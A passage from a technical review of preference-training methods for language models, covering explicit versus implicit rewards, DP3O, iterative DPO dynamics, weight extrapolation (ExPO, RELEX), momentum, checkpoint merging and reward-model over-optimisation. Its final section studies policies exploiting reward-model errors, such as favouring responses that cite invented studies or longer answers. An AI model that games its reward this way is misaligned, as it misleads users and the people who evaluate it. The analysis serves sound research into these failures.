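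Fresh sampling can produce a falsehood that is missing from the stored comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons must extrapolate to score it, so finding the falsehood helps only if the reward model extrapolates better than the policy's own implicit reward.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

There is good evidence that explicit reward models usually generalize better than the implicit reward learned by DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage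 points on average and by up to 7.

Online training needs this kind of generalisation because the policy's responses move away from the original data. Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of online training by a gap between generation and verification, meaning that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A simple reward function may therefore be easier to learn from few labels than the complicated policy that maximises it. Training against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They tested several other explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit of fresh samples, and found the least evidence against the gap.

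Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained an implicit and an explicit reward on random labels, starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward memorised the labels almost perfectly in three passes over the data, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. They attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in an explicit model and produces one number per response. In a policy, it has 103 million parameters, and the implicit reward adds up a separate score for every token. The test shows which reward fits noise more readily rather than what each can represent, because the rest of the network is the same and an explicit model of that size could probably memorise the labels with longer or faster training.

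Two experiments help separate the effects of fresh responses and an explicit labeller. Both ran iterative DPO, once with labels from an explicit reward model and once with labels from the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, and Zhang and colleagues report average win rates in a simulation.

| Training | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
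| Offline DPO | 10.09% | 63.26% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit labels | 11.13% | 66.76% |
| Iterative DPO, explicit labels | 13.86% | 72.69% |

In both cases, new responses with implicit labels account for about a third of the gain over offline DPO, and the explicit reward model adds the other two thirds. The split is rough because the two effects depend on each other, since an explicit model can only improve labels on responses that have been generated.

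The DICE experiments gave the opposite ranking. On the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than a separate reward model did. An implicit reward may do better on responses similar to its policy's own, but Zhang and colleagues found the separate model more accurate on newly generated responses too. A developer with a few hundred spare labels can use them to check which is better for their task.

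### DP3O

If most of the benefit comes from the explicit reward model, a developer might get it without generating new responses. Zhang and colleagues propose Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), which fits an explicit reward model to the stored comparisons and uses it to predict a preference probability for each of the same pairs. It then trains the policy on a mixture of the recorded labels and these probabilities.

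Let $\hat p$ be the explicit model's probability that the response labelled as better really is preferred, and $d$ the difference in implicit reward between that response and the other. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p\,\big]\log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha = 0$ the policy learns only from the predicted probabilities. The push towards the labelled winner is

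$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p - \sigma(d)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and an accurate reward model, this equals $\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(d)$, the average push that DPO would give if annotators labelled the same pair many times. DP3O therefore removes much of the annotator noise from each update. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $d = 0$. If the explicit model gives the labelled winner a 90% chance of being preferred, the push is 0.42, close to DPO's 0.5. If it gives the winner only a 20% chance, the push is −0.14, so the policy moves slightly away from a response that the annotator probably chose by mistake.

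Zhang and colleagues prove that using the true probabilities would reduce the variance of the loss. With estimated probabilities, their bound adds a penalty proportional to $1-\alpha$ and to the explicit reward model's error, so a poor model can cancel the benefit.

The test used about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and an explicit reward model of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Each win rate in the table is the average of two, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. The baseline d-DPO trains the policy to match the explicit model's rewards instead of its probabilities.

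| Method | New responses | Hours | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.92 | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| d-DPO | 0 | 1.54 | 64.59% | 55.26% | 37.83% |
| DP3O | 0 | 1.55 | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | about 37,600 | 2.67 | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |

DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took about a third of the extra time that iterative DPO needs. Zhang and colleagues call its performance "comparable" to iterative DPO, which is generous when the labels are clean, because DP3O still trails by 4.7 points on average and by nearly 8 points against the dataset's preferred responses. Iterative training also improved, to 74.25%, when it used the soft probabilities, so DP3O's loss function is useful even to a developer who can sample new responses.

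When the team flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O was 5 points ahead of iterative DPO. By the rule that random errors at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply a label's value by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the 4,700 labels are then worth about 750 unflipped labels, and at 45% they are worth 47. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's predictions about the best and worst responses as firm labels, so it is harmed most when those predictions are poor.

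The clean condition is probably closer to real human data, though. The simulated annotator already preferred the lower-reward response in roughly 30% of pairs before any labels were flipped. People agreed with each other 63% of the time on these dialogues, which would imply an error rate of about 25% if their errors were independent.

The gains were small on larger models. With Mistral-7B, DP3O had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for d-DPO. With Llama-3-8B, it had 19.3%, against 18.2% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues took baseline results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in setup could account for some of the lead. DP3O also left both models worse at school mathematics than before preference training.

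### What happens over many rounds

Iterative training feeds each policy's responses into the next round, and many developers also replace the reference policy with the latest model. If each round is solved exactly, replacing the reference has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. The first round produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. With that policy as the new reference, the next round multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $t$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t r/\beta}$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.01$. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of the probability after one round at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% after five.

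Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this feedback for IPO, which works with win probabilities instead of rewards, and reach similar conclusions for DPO. In their model, the next policy gives response $i$ a probability

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\rho}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\rho}\; e^{W_t(i)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ sets how far the reference policy follows the latest model, and $W_t(i)$ is the chance that response $i$ beats a response from the round's sampling mixture. A share $\lambda$ of that mixture comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

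If annotators have a consistent ranking, the policy concentrates on the top response. Suppose there are two responses and annotators prefer one of them 60% of the time. Each round adds $0.1/\beta$ to the log-odds in its favour, so the log-odds settle at $0.1/(\beta(1-\rho))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference ($\rho = 0$) gives the preferred response a probability of 73%, while $\rho = 0.9$ gives it odds of 22,000 to 1. At $\rho = 1$ the odds grow without limit. Users would then see only one of two nearly equal answers, and a more varied starting model would only delay this.

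If preferences go round in circles, the policy may never settle. With three responses, each beating the next with probability $\tfrac12 + m$, Chen and colleagues show that the balanced policy is unstable when

$$\rho^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

For 70–30 preferences ($m = 0.2$), $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed reference, the left side is 1.33 if all responses come from the current policy, and the policy keeps shifting from one response to another. If half the responses come from a fixed source, the left side falls to 0.33, and a separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point. In this setting, using older responses makes training more stable and also reduces sampling.

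Their experiments run these equations for 3,000 rounds on preferences built from human ratings, not on language models. Oscillation and concentration both became widespread as $\rho$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased. But only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences contained cycles, even though comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality made cycles more likely. Real training usually lasts only a few rounds, so concentration seems a more practical concern than endless cycling.

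Keeping the reference policy fixed limits the feedback, as does restarting from the initial weights each round, as in Google DeepMind's periodic scheme. Merging the models from successive rounds may also help. None of these methods protects against a bad reward model. In the test with 45% flipped labels, the reference policy's influence could not make up for the wrong labels, and iterative DPO's win rate fell from 19% after the first round to 13% and then 11%.

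A fixed reference can also reduce accuracy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, shorter solutions were initially more likely to be correct, and with a fixed reference the policy learned to write shorter and shorter ones until its accuracy dropped. Refreshing the reference prevented this, but the policy's choice of tokens still became much less varied.

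## Extrapolating and averaging model weights instead of training further

Even semi-online training generates and labels responses throughout the run. A developer can avoid some of this work by stopping early and calculating a better model from saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Extrapolation moves the weights further in the direction training has already moved them. Averaging blends several checkpoints from one run, which pulls the weights back towards earlier versions. Both methods need little more than arithmetic, but they can only use what the checkpoints have already learned.

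### A step beyond the last checkpoint

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose the simplest version, ExPO, in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before preference training and $\theta_1$ the weights after some of it. The new model is

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets the length of the step.

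The argument for it uses a function $\omega(\theta)$ that measures how well a model satisfies people's preferences, such as its average reward on a set of prompts. Write $v = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ for the change that training has made. Over short distances a smooth function is almost a straight line, so

$$\omega(\theta_0 + \gamma v) \approx \omega(\theta_0) + \gamma\, \nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot v$$

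At $\gamma = 1$ the left side is the score of the trained model. If training improved the model, the slope $\nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot v$ must be positive, and a $\gamma$ above 1 should raise the score further. ExPO sets $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. The argument holds only if the whole move, $(1+\alpha)v$, is short enough for the linear approximation to be accurate.

Some evidence suggests that preference training changes a model's weights only slightly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that it had moved the weights 1/28 as far as the earlier fine-tuning on example answers. They also blended the weights of several released models with those of their starting points. Scores rose steadily from the starting model's to the released model's as $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 1. This supports the approximation between the two checkpoints, but ExPO needs it to hold beyond the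 second.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, the objective is $-(\theta - 1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$, and training has moved $\theta$ from 0 to 0.4.

| Model | $\theta$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 |
| Partly trained | 0.4 | −0.36 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 1.6 | −0.36 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 2.0 | −1 |

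A step of 1.5 reaches the optimum, a step of 3 gains nothing, and a step of 4 leaves the model as bad as it was at the start. A straight line through the first two rows would give 0.28 at $\alpha = 1$, which is above the highest possible value. The approximation shows which direction to move but not how far, so a developer has to try several values of $\alpha$ and measure the results.

For extrapolation to help, the objective must still be rising at $\theta_1$. The trained model can beat the starting one without meeting this condition. If training had overshot to 1.5, the objective would have improved from −1 to −0.25, but any further step in the same direction would make the model worse.

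With more than one weight, extrapolation can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose two weights should both reach 1, with the same penalty for each, and training has moved them to 0.4 and 0.1. The best point on the line is about (1.18, 0.29), where the objective is −0.53. Further training could bring both weights to 1 and the objective to 0, which no value of $\alpha$ can do.

### What extrapolation does to a policy

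The effect on the policy is easiest to see if the scores from which the network computes its probabilities change in proportion to the weights. For a fixed list of responses, the extrapolated policy is then

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $\pi_1$ is the exact optimum for some reward $r$ and penalty $\beta$, then $\pi_2$ is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{(1+\alpha)r/\beta}$, which is the optimum for the same reward with a penalty of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. Extrapolating a fully trained model with $\alpha = 1$ would therefore have the same effect as halving $\beta$ and training again. If training stopped too early, extrapolation can make up for some of the missing steps.

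In both cases, extrapolation multiplies every difference in implicit reward by $1+\alpha$ and reverses none of them. Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.2, and a round of training estimates this gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The policy will favour the worse answer about 34% of the time. Extrapolation enlarges the gap and the error equally, so the figure stays at 34% for any $\alpha$, and only the strength of the policy's preference increases.

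Nine rounds of training, each building on the last, would multiply the gap by nine. If the rounds' errors were independent, the combined error would be only three times that of one round, and the policy would favour the worse answer 12% of the time. New rounds help less when the same reward model labels all of them, because many of its errors recur. But they can also produce responses that no earlier pair contained, which extrapolation cannot do.

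### Replacing four fifths of a training run

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. Full training was one pass of DPO over 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, or 478 updates. They also trained models for 10%, 20% and 40% of those updates, extrapolated each one, and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model had a win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of training | Chosen $\alpha$ | DPO alone | DPO and ExPO |
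|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model extrapolated after a fifth of the training beat the fully trained one by 4 points. Training it and searching for $\alpha$ took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for full training, which saves only $36 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. Using fewer labels could save far more. A fifth of one pass uses only about 12,000 pairs, so if people labelled the pairs at $1.30 each, leaving out the other 49,000 would save around $63,000.

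However, the search for $\alpha$ used an existing reward model. For each candidate value, the extrapolated model answered 1,000 separate prompts, and Zheng and colleagues kept the value with the highest average reward. The preference data behind that reward model had to be collected first, and a developer without a reward model would need labels to compare the candidates.

The plain DPO models did not benefit from this search. With it, the fully trained model reached 20.2%, which reduces the shorter run's lead to about one point. Zheng and colleagues also trained the plain models on the 1,000 extra prompts with their labels, to test whether that was a better use of them. For the model trained on 20% of the data, this raised the average reward by 0.09, compared with 1.71 for ExPO.

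They then applied ExPO to twelve released models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, which other developers had trained with offline DPO, iterative DPO or online RLHF. The best $\alpha$ for these models was between 0.1 and 0.5. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by up to 4.5 points, and scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point chat benchmark, rose by up to 0.37.

Effects outside chat were less predictable. All twelve models improved on TruthfulQA, but on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, six improved and six got worse. One Zephyr model rose from 11.4% to 27.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with iterative DPO fell from 67.3% to 59.6%. A developer who chooses $\alpha$ using only a chat reward model would not notice such a loss.

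### When the direction is bad

When $\alpha$ was too large, the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop, which corresponds to the right-hand side of the one-weight example. This problem is easy to catch with a search over $\alpha$, but a bad direction is harder to repair.

The weak result at 40% of training seems to be a case of this. Preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a policy can match many of the labels by writing longer answers. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model learned this shortcut from longer training. Even a small $\alpha$ then made its answers much longer with little gain in reward.

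They tested the idea by training on length-biased data. After 10% of the usual steps, this model had an average reward of 4.62, compared with 3.59 for a model trained on random pairs. After extrapolation, the length-biased model scored 4.69 and the random-pairs model scored 5.82. At 40% of the steps, even $\alpha = 0.1$ did not improve the length-biased model. So the checkpoint with the higher score can be the worse one to extrapolate from. Raising the learning rate or repeating the 20% sample for more epochs also raised the trained model's score but lowered the score of the best extrapolated model.

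Training on too little data also gives a poor direction for extrapolation. With 5% of the pairs, Zheng and colleagues needed $\alpha = 25$ and reached a reward of only 4.79, compared with 6.08 for the 20% sample. Some of ExPO's success with random pairs may come from longer responses. Extrapolating the 20% model nearly doubled its average response length, from 294 to 567 tokens, although the length-adjusted win rate should remove much of that advantage.

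Finally, $\theta_1$ has to come from preference training that started at $\theta_0$. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version made the results worse, and so did using two separately trained models. When those two came from different pretrained models, the output collapsed.

### Extrapolating several objectives at once

Preference training often has more than one goal. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trains one policy to be more helpful and another to be less harmful, both with DPO and from the same starting weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two changes in the weights, the combined model is

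$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + (\lambda_1 + \phi_1)\,v_1 + (\lambda_2 + \phi_2)\,v_2$$

The $\lambda$ terms, which sum to one, average the two policies, and the $\phi$ terms extrapolate. A developer can change the balance between the goals without retraining.

Averaging alone may change the weights too little. Suppose that adding $v_1$ raises helpfulness by 2 points and lowers harmlessness by 0.5, and that adding $v_2$ raises harmlessness by 1 and lowers helpfulness by 0.5. Adding half of each raises helpfulness by 0.75 and harmlessness by 0.25, while adding both in full raises them by 1.5 and 0.5. As with ExPO, summing the effects this way is reliable only for small changes to the weights. If the losses were larger than the gains, extrapolating would make the conflict worse.

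Liu tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of prompts. The extrapolated policy had the highest helpfulness score in all 20 combinations and the best harmlessness score in 16. Some of the increases are suspiciously large. For the first-generation Llama model on AlpacaEval prompts, the helpfulness score was 13.1, compared with 3.9 for the policy trained only to be helpful. The scores come from a reward model and a cost model released with the training data, and a policy this far from its starting point could be exploiting errors in those models. The method avoids a separate training run for each balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it does not produce preference pairs in which the two goals conflict, such as answers to a request for medical advice where the most helpful answer is also the riskiest.

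### Adding momentum to iterative training

Extrapolation can also speed up training that continues to collect data. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) starts from iterative DPO in which each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Each round maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. This is a proximal-point method, which replaces one hard optimisation problem with a series of easier ones, each penalising distance from the previous solution.

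A standard way to speed up such methods is Nesterov's momentum, which carries each step a little further in the direction of the last change. Let $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\pi_{t+1}$ be the policies that come out of two successive rounds of training. The policy for the next round is

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \hat\pi_{t+1}\left(\frac{\hat\pi_{t+1}}{\hat\pi_t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This policy writes the next responses and serves as the next reference. After the final round, the developer keeps the trained policy and does not extrapolate it. He and colleagues describe ExPO as a version of their method with a single round, except that ExPO returns the model after the extrapolation.

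If the reward learned in every round is the true reward $r$, three ordinary rounds give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{3r/\beta}$. With momentum $\alpha = 0.3$, the coefficient of $r/\beta$ is 1 after the first round, 2.3 after the second and 3.69 after the third. In the long run, each round with momentum counts as $1/(1-\alpha) \approx 1.43$ ordinary rounds. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the better answer has probability 95.3% after three rounds without momentum and 97.6% with it.

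The main theorem bounds how much reward the final policy loses compared with always giving the best response, without counting any KL penalty. Write $b = (1-\alpha)\beta$. For $T$ rounds with $N$ labels each, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, He and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\frac{b}{T} + \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{K\,T}{N}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

where $K$ adds up a penalty for each round that is larger the more poorly the round covers the responses that matter, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The first term is the error from stopping after $T$ rounds, and momentum shrinks it by the factor $1-\alpha$. The second is the error from having few labels, and momentum enlarges it. At $\alpha = 0.3$, keeping the second term unchanged for the same number of rounds takes about twice as many labels per round. If the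 best response leads all others by a fixed margin, a further theorem shows that the policy approaches it exponentially fast, again with a rate $1/(1-\alpha)$ times higher.

This is less than momentum achieves elsewhere. For smooth convex problems, Nesterov's method improves the error from order $1/T$ to order $1/T^2$, while here the order stays the same. Apart from their effect on $K$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ enter the bound only through $b$. In theory, a developer could get much the same speed-up by running ordinary iterative DPO with a 30% weaker KL penalty. He and colleagues compare momentum with ordinary DPO but don't vary the penalty, which could show whether momentum has any advantage over weakening it.

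### Errors from inexact rounds

The guarantee is for extrapolated policies, but the experiments extrapolate weights. Applying the formula directly would require running two models for every token, so He and colleagues use $\hat\theta_{t+1} + \alpha(\hat\theta_{t+1} - \hat\theta_t)$ instead. The two methods are equivalent only if the network's scores are linear in its weights, which isn't true of a transformer because it multiplies many layers together.

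For example, if a score is the product of two weights and training moves both from 1 to 1.2, the score rises from 1 to 1.44. For $\alpha = 0.3$, extrapolating the score gives 1.57 and extrapolating the weights gives 1.59. For $\alpha = 4$, the results are 3.2 and 4. Extrapolating the weights instead of the score is therefore reasonable for this method's short steps, but much less so for the long steps that ExPO takes from a partly trained model.

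The theorem also assumes that each round minimises its loss exactly and that the network can represent the result. In practice, rounds stop after about one epoch. If a round stops early and learns 60% of every reward difference, it acts like an exact round with a stronger penalty, and extrapolation partly corrects for this. If it learns some differences wrongly, extrapolation makes them worse. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a mistake of 0.1 in the first round grows to 0.14 by the end of the third.

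Ordinary iterative DPO has a milder form of the same problem. Once a mistaken policy becomes the reference, the next round adds to it without re-estimating the reward learned in earlier rounds. Later rounds can dilute the mistake but do not remove it. With a fixed reference, each round re-estimates the whole reward and can correct the mistake.

He and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct in three rounds of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A separate model, PairRM, ranked the policy's responses, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model started at 17.1%.

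| Round | Iterative DPO | With momentum, after training | With momentum, after extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.35% | 25.35% | 28.23% |
| 2 | 26.92% | 29.56% | 29.73% |
| 3 | 29.95% | 31.73% | – |

Two rounds with momentum did nearly as well as three without it, which would save a third of the responses and labels. After the first round, extrapolation alone beat a second round of ordinary training. After the second round, it added only 0.17 points, while the next round of training on new responses added 2. Extrapolation seems to stop helping quickly unless the model is trained on new data between steps.

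These differences are not much larger than the noise. When the team varied $\alpha$ after the first round, the win rate was 27.4% at 0.1, 25.3% at 0.2, 28.2% at 0.3 and 24.4% at 0.4. If $\alpha$ had a smooth effect, the win rate would not rise and fall like this. The value they used, 0.3, also had the highest first-round result on this benchmark, so the 1.8-point lead after three rounds may be partly luck. On MT-Bench, the final model scored 7.53, above iterative DPO's 7.43 but below the 7.64 of the model before any of this training. It did better than both on the five tasks other than mathematics, coding and reasoning.

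Because momentum keeps the rounds of sampling and labelling, it also keeps their benefits. The saving is smaller than ExPO's for the same reason.

### Following a longer path of checkpoints

ExPO extrapolates along a line through two checkpoints, so noise in the second one affects the line's direction. RELEX, the method Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, uses every checkpoint from the early part of a run. They tested it only on mathematics with automatically checked answers, not on preferences, so the results show what extrapolation can do when rewards are reliable.

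RELEX treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Save the matrix after every update and subtract its starting value.
2. Find the single direction that accounts for most of these changes, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction, and fit a straight line to the distances over time.
4. Extend the line to a later update and calculate the matrix for that point.

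The approximation is rank-one because one direction describes the whole path. The distances rose almost linearly, with $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices (a perfect line has an $R^2$ of 1). The arithmetic takes little compute, but saving 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model requires about 1.6 terabytes of storage at two bytes per weight.

Full training took 500 GRPO updates. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark for RELEX and ExPO, which each used only the first part of that run.

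| Model | Updates used | Start | Full training | RELEX | ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75 | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 85.5% |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models with 15% of the updates and came close on the largest with 20%. However, most of the gain came from early training. The models that RELEX predicted for update 100 from the first 75 updates already had between two thirds and five sixths of the full gain.

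Keeping a single direction seems to filter out noise. On the smallest model, fitting lines to the raw weights gave 70.7%, and keeping five or ten directions gave about the same. A cubic curve fitted the early checkpoints but failed beyond them, with 0.1% accuracy at update 500.

Linear extrapolation also fails if extended too far. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a line through the first 50 updates gave 86.2% accuracy when extended to update 400, 57.4% at 750 and 22.7% at 1,000, far below the starting model. Fitting the line to 125 updates kept accuracy at 85.6% even at update 1,000. The pattern reversed for the 4-billion-parameter model, where fitting the line to the most updates gave the lowest accuracy at update 1,000, 50.9%. A developer would need a set of test problems to find out how far to extrapolate.

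Skipping 80–85% of the updates also avoids generating responses for them, which saves a lot of compute. In preference training it could save labels too, but there are reasons to doubt this. DPO's average update on a pair shrinks as the implicit reward gap approaches the true gap, so extrapolating linearly from early checkpoints might overshoot. The main direction of the weight changes could include a preference for long answers, which filtering out random noise would not remove. A policy that skips the later updates also never makes the new kinds of mistakes that annotators would have corrected during them.

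### Averaging the rounds

Averaging addresses a different problem. When labels are noisy and each policy becomes the next reference, the model can get worse after a few rounds. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, replace the latest policy with a blend of all the policies so far, and use the blend as the next reference:

$$\theta^* = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

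Each checkpoint's share $\alpha_t$ in the average is learned from the preference data, while the checkpoints' own weights stay frozen. Noisy labels can do little damage at this step because there are so few numbers to fit. An extra loss term favours even shares, because without it one checkpoint tends to get all the weight.

If every round is exact and the network's scores are linear in the weights, the policy's progress can be measured in multiples of $r/\beta$. With a fixed reference, progress stays at 1 after every round, and with the latest policy as reference it goes to 1, 2 and 3. Merging is a compromise between these two usual choices. An equal blend that includes the starting model slows the policy relative to using the latest one, giving 1, 1.5 and 1.83.

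Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on 12,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In each round, a reward model labelled the new responses, and they flipped a share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The first round is the same for both methods because there is nothing to merge yet.

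| Labels flipped | First round | Latest policy as reference: second / third round | Merged reference: second / third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% / 63.9% | 66.1% / 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% / 59.7% | 62.9% / 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% / 53.2% | 57.4% / 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% / 49.0% | 51.3% / 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% / 42.8% | 48.5% / 46.4% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round, while the merged version kept improving. A simple average of the policies reached 63.7% in the third round, so learning each policy's share accounts for more than half of the 8.7-point advantage. This effect is surprisingly large for a change in two or three numbers, and it depends on the strength of the term that favours even shares, with final win rates between 63.0% and 67.1% at other settings.

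Fu and Xue attribute the improvement to less build-up of label noise. But merging gained 6.9 points even when they flipped no labels, so it probably also limits drift from other causes, such as the reward model's own errors. In the last row, most labels are wrong, and the merged version does better only because it learns less from them. A fixed reference or a larger $\beta$ would be a simpler way to limit drift, but the comparison includes neither.

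Merging does not reduce the number of responses or labels needed, since every round still requires a full set of both. It helps by making the third round's data improve the model instead of damaging it. Merging does not reveal which labels were wrong, and when half of them are flipped, no choice of mixing proportions recovers the missing information.

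## Over-optimising a reward model learned from few labels

A reward model fitted to few labels makes more mistakes than one fitted to many, and policy training amplifies some of them. Training raises the probability of the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training continues, overrated responses make up more of the policy's output. Eventually the true reward levels off or falls while the measured reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. A policy trained with few labels can therefore seem adequate early in training but later perform worse than one trained with many.

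### Choosing the best of *n*

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the responses' true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance $v$. The winner's average true reward is then $1/(1+v)$ times its average score, or half the score when $v = 1$.

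Now suppose that one response in 1,000 also cites an invented study. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it a score of 8.

| $n$ | Normal errors only: score / true reward | With the rare flaw: score / true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 / 1.09 | 2.23 / 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.55 / 1.77 | 3.97 / 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 / 2.29 | 6.74 / 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 / 2.72 | 8.00 / −1.00 |

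If the errors are only normally distributed, the true reward rises half as fast as the score but never falls. Adding the flaw makes the true reward peak near $n = 100$, and by $n = 10{,}000$ the selected response almost always cites the invented study.

More labels help with both kinds of error. If $v$ is inversely proportional to the number of labels, quadrupling the labels raises the real share of the score from 50% to 80%. The reward model also needs examples of the flaw to learn about it. A random set of 500 comparisons covers 1,000 responses and has a 37% chance of containing no invented study, while 5,000 comparisons contain about ten.

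### How over-optimisation depends on the number of labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then measured the true reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

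$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it continued to fit the data up to $n = 60{,}000$.

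With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, even though the gold model's labels contained no noise. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. Above 2,000 comparisons, more labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. The threshold isn't the same for every task. Muldrew and colleagues improved film reviews substantially with 256 labels, but that task had a single, simple criterion.

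A formula for the number of labels came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

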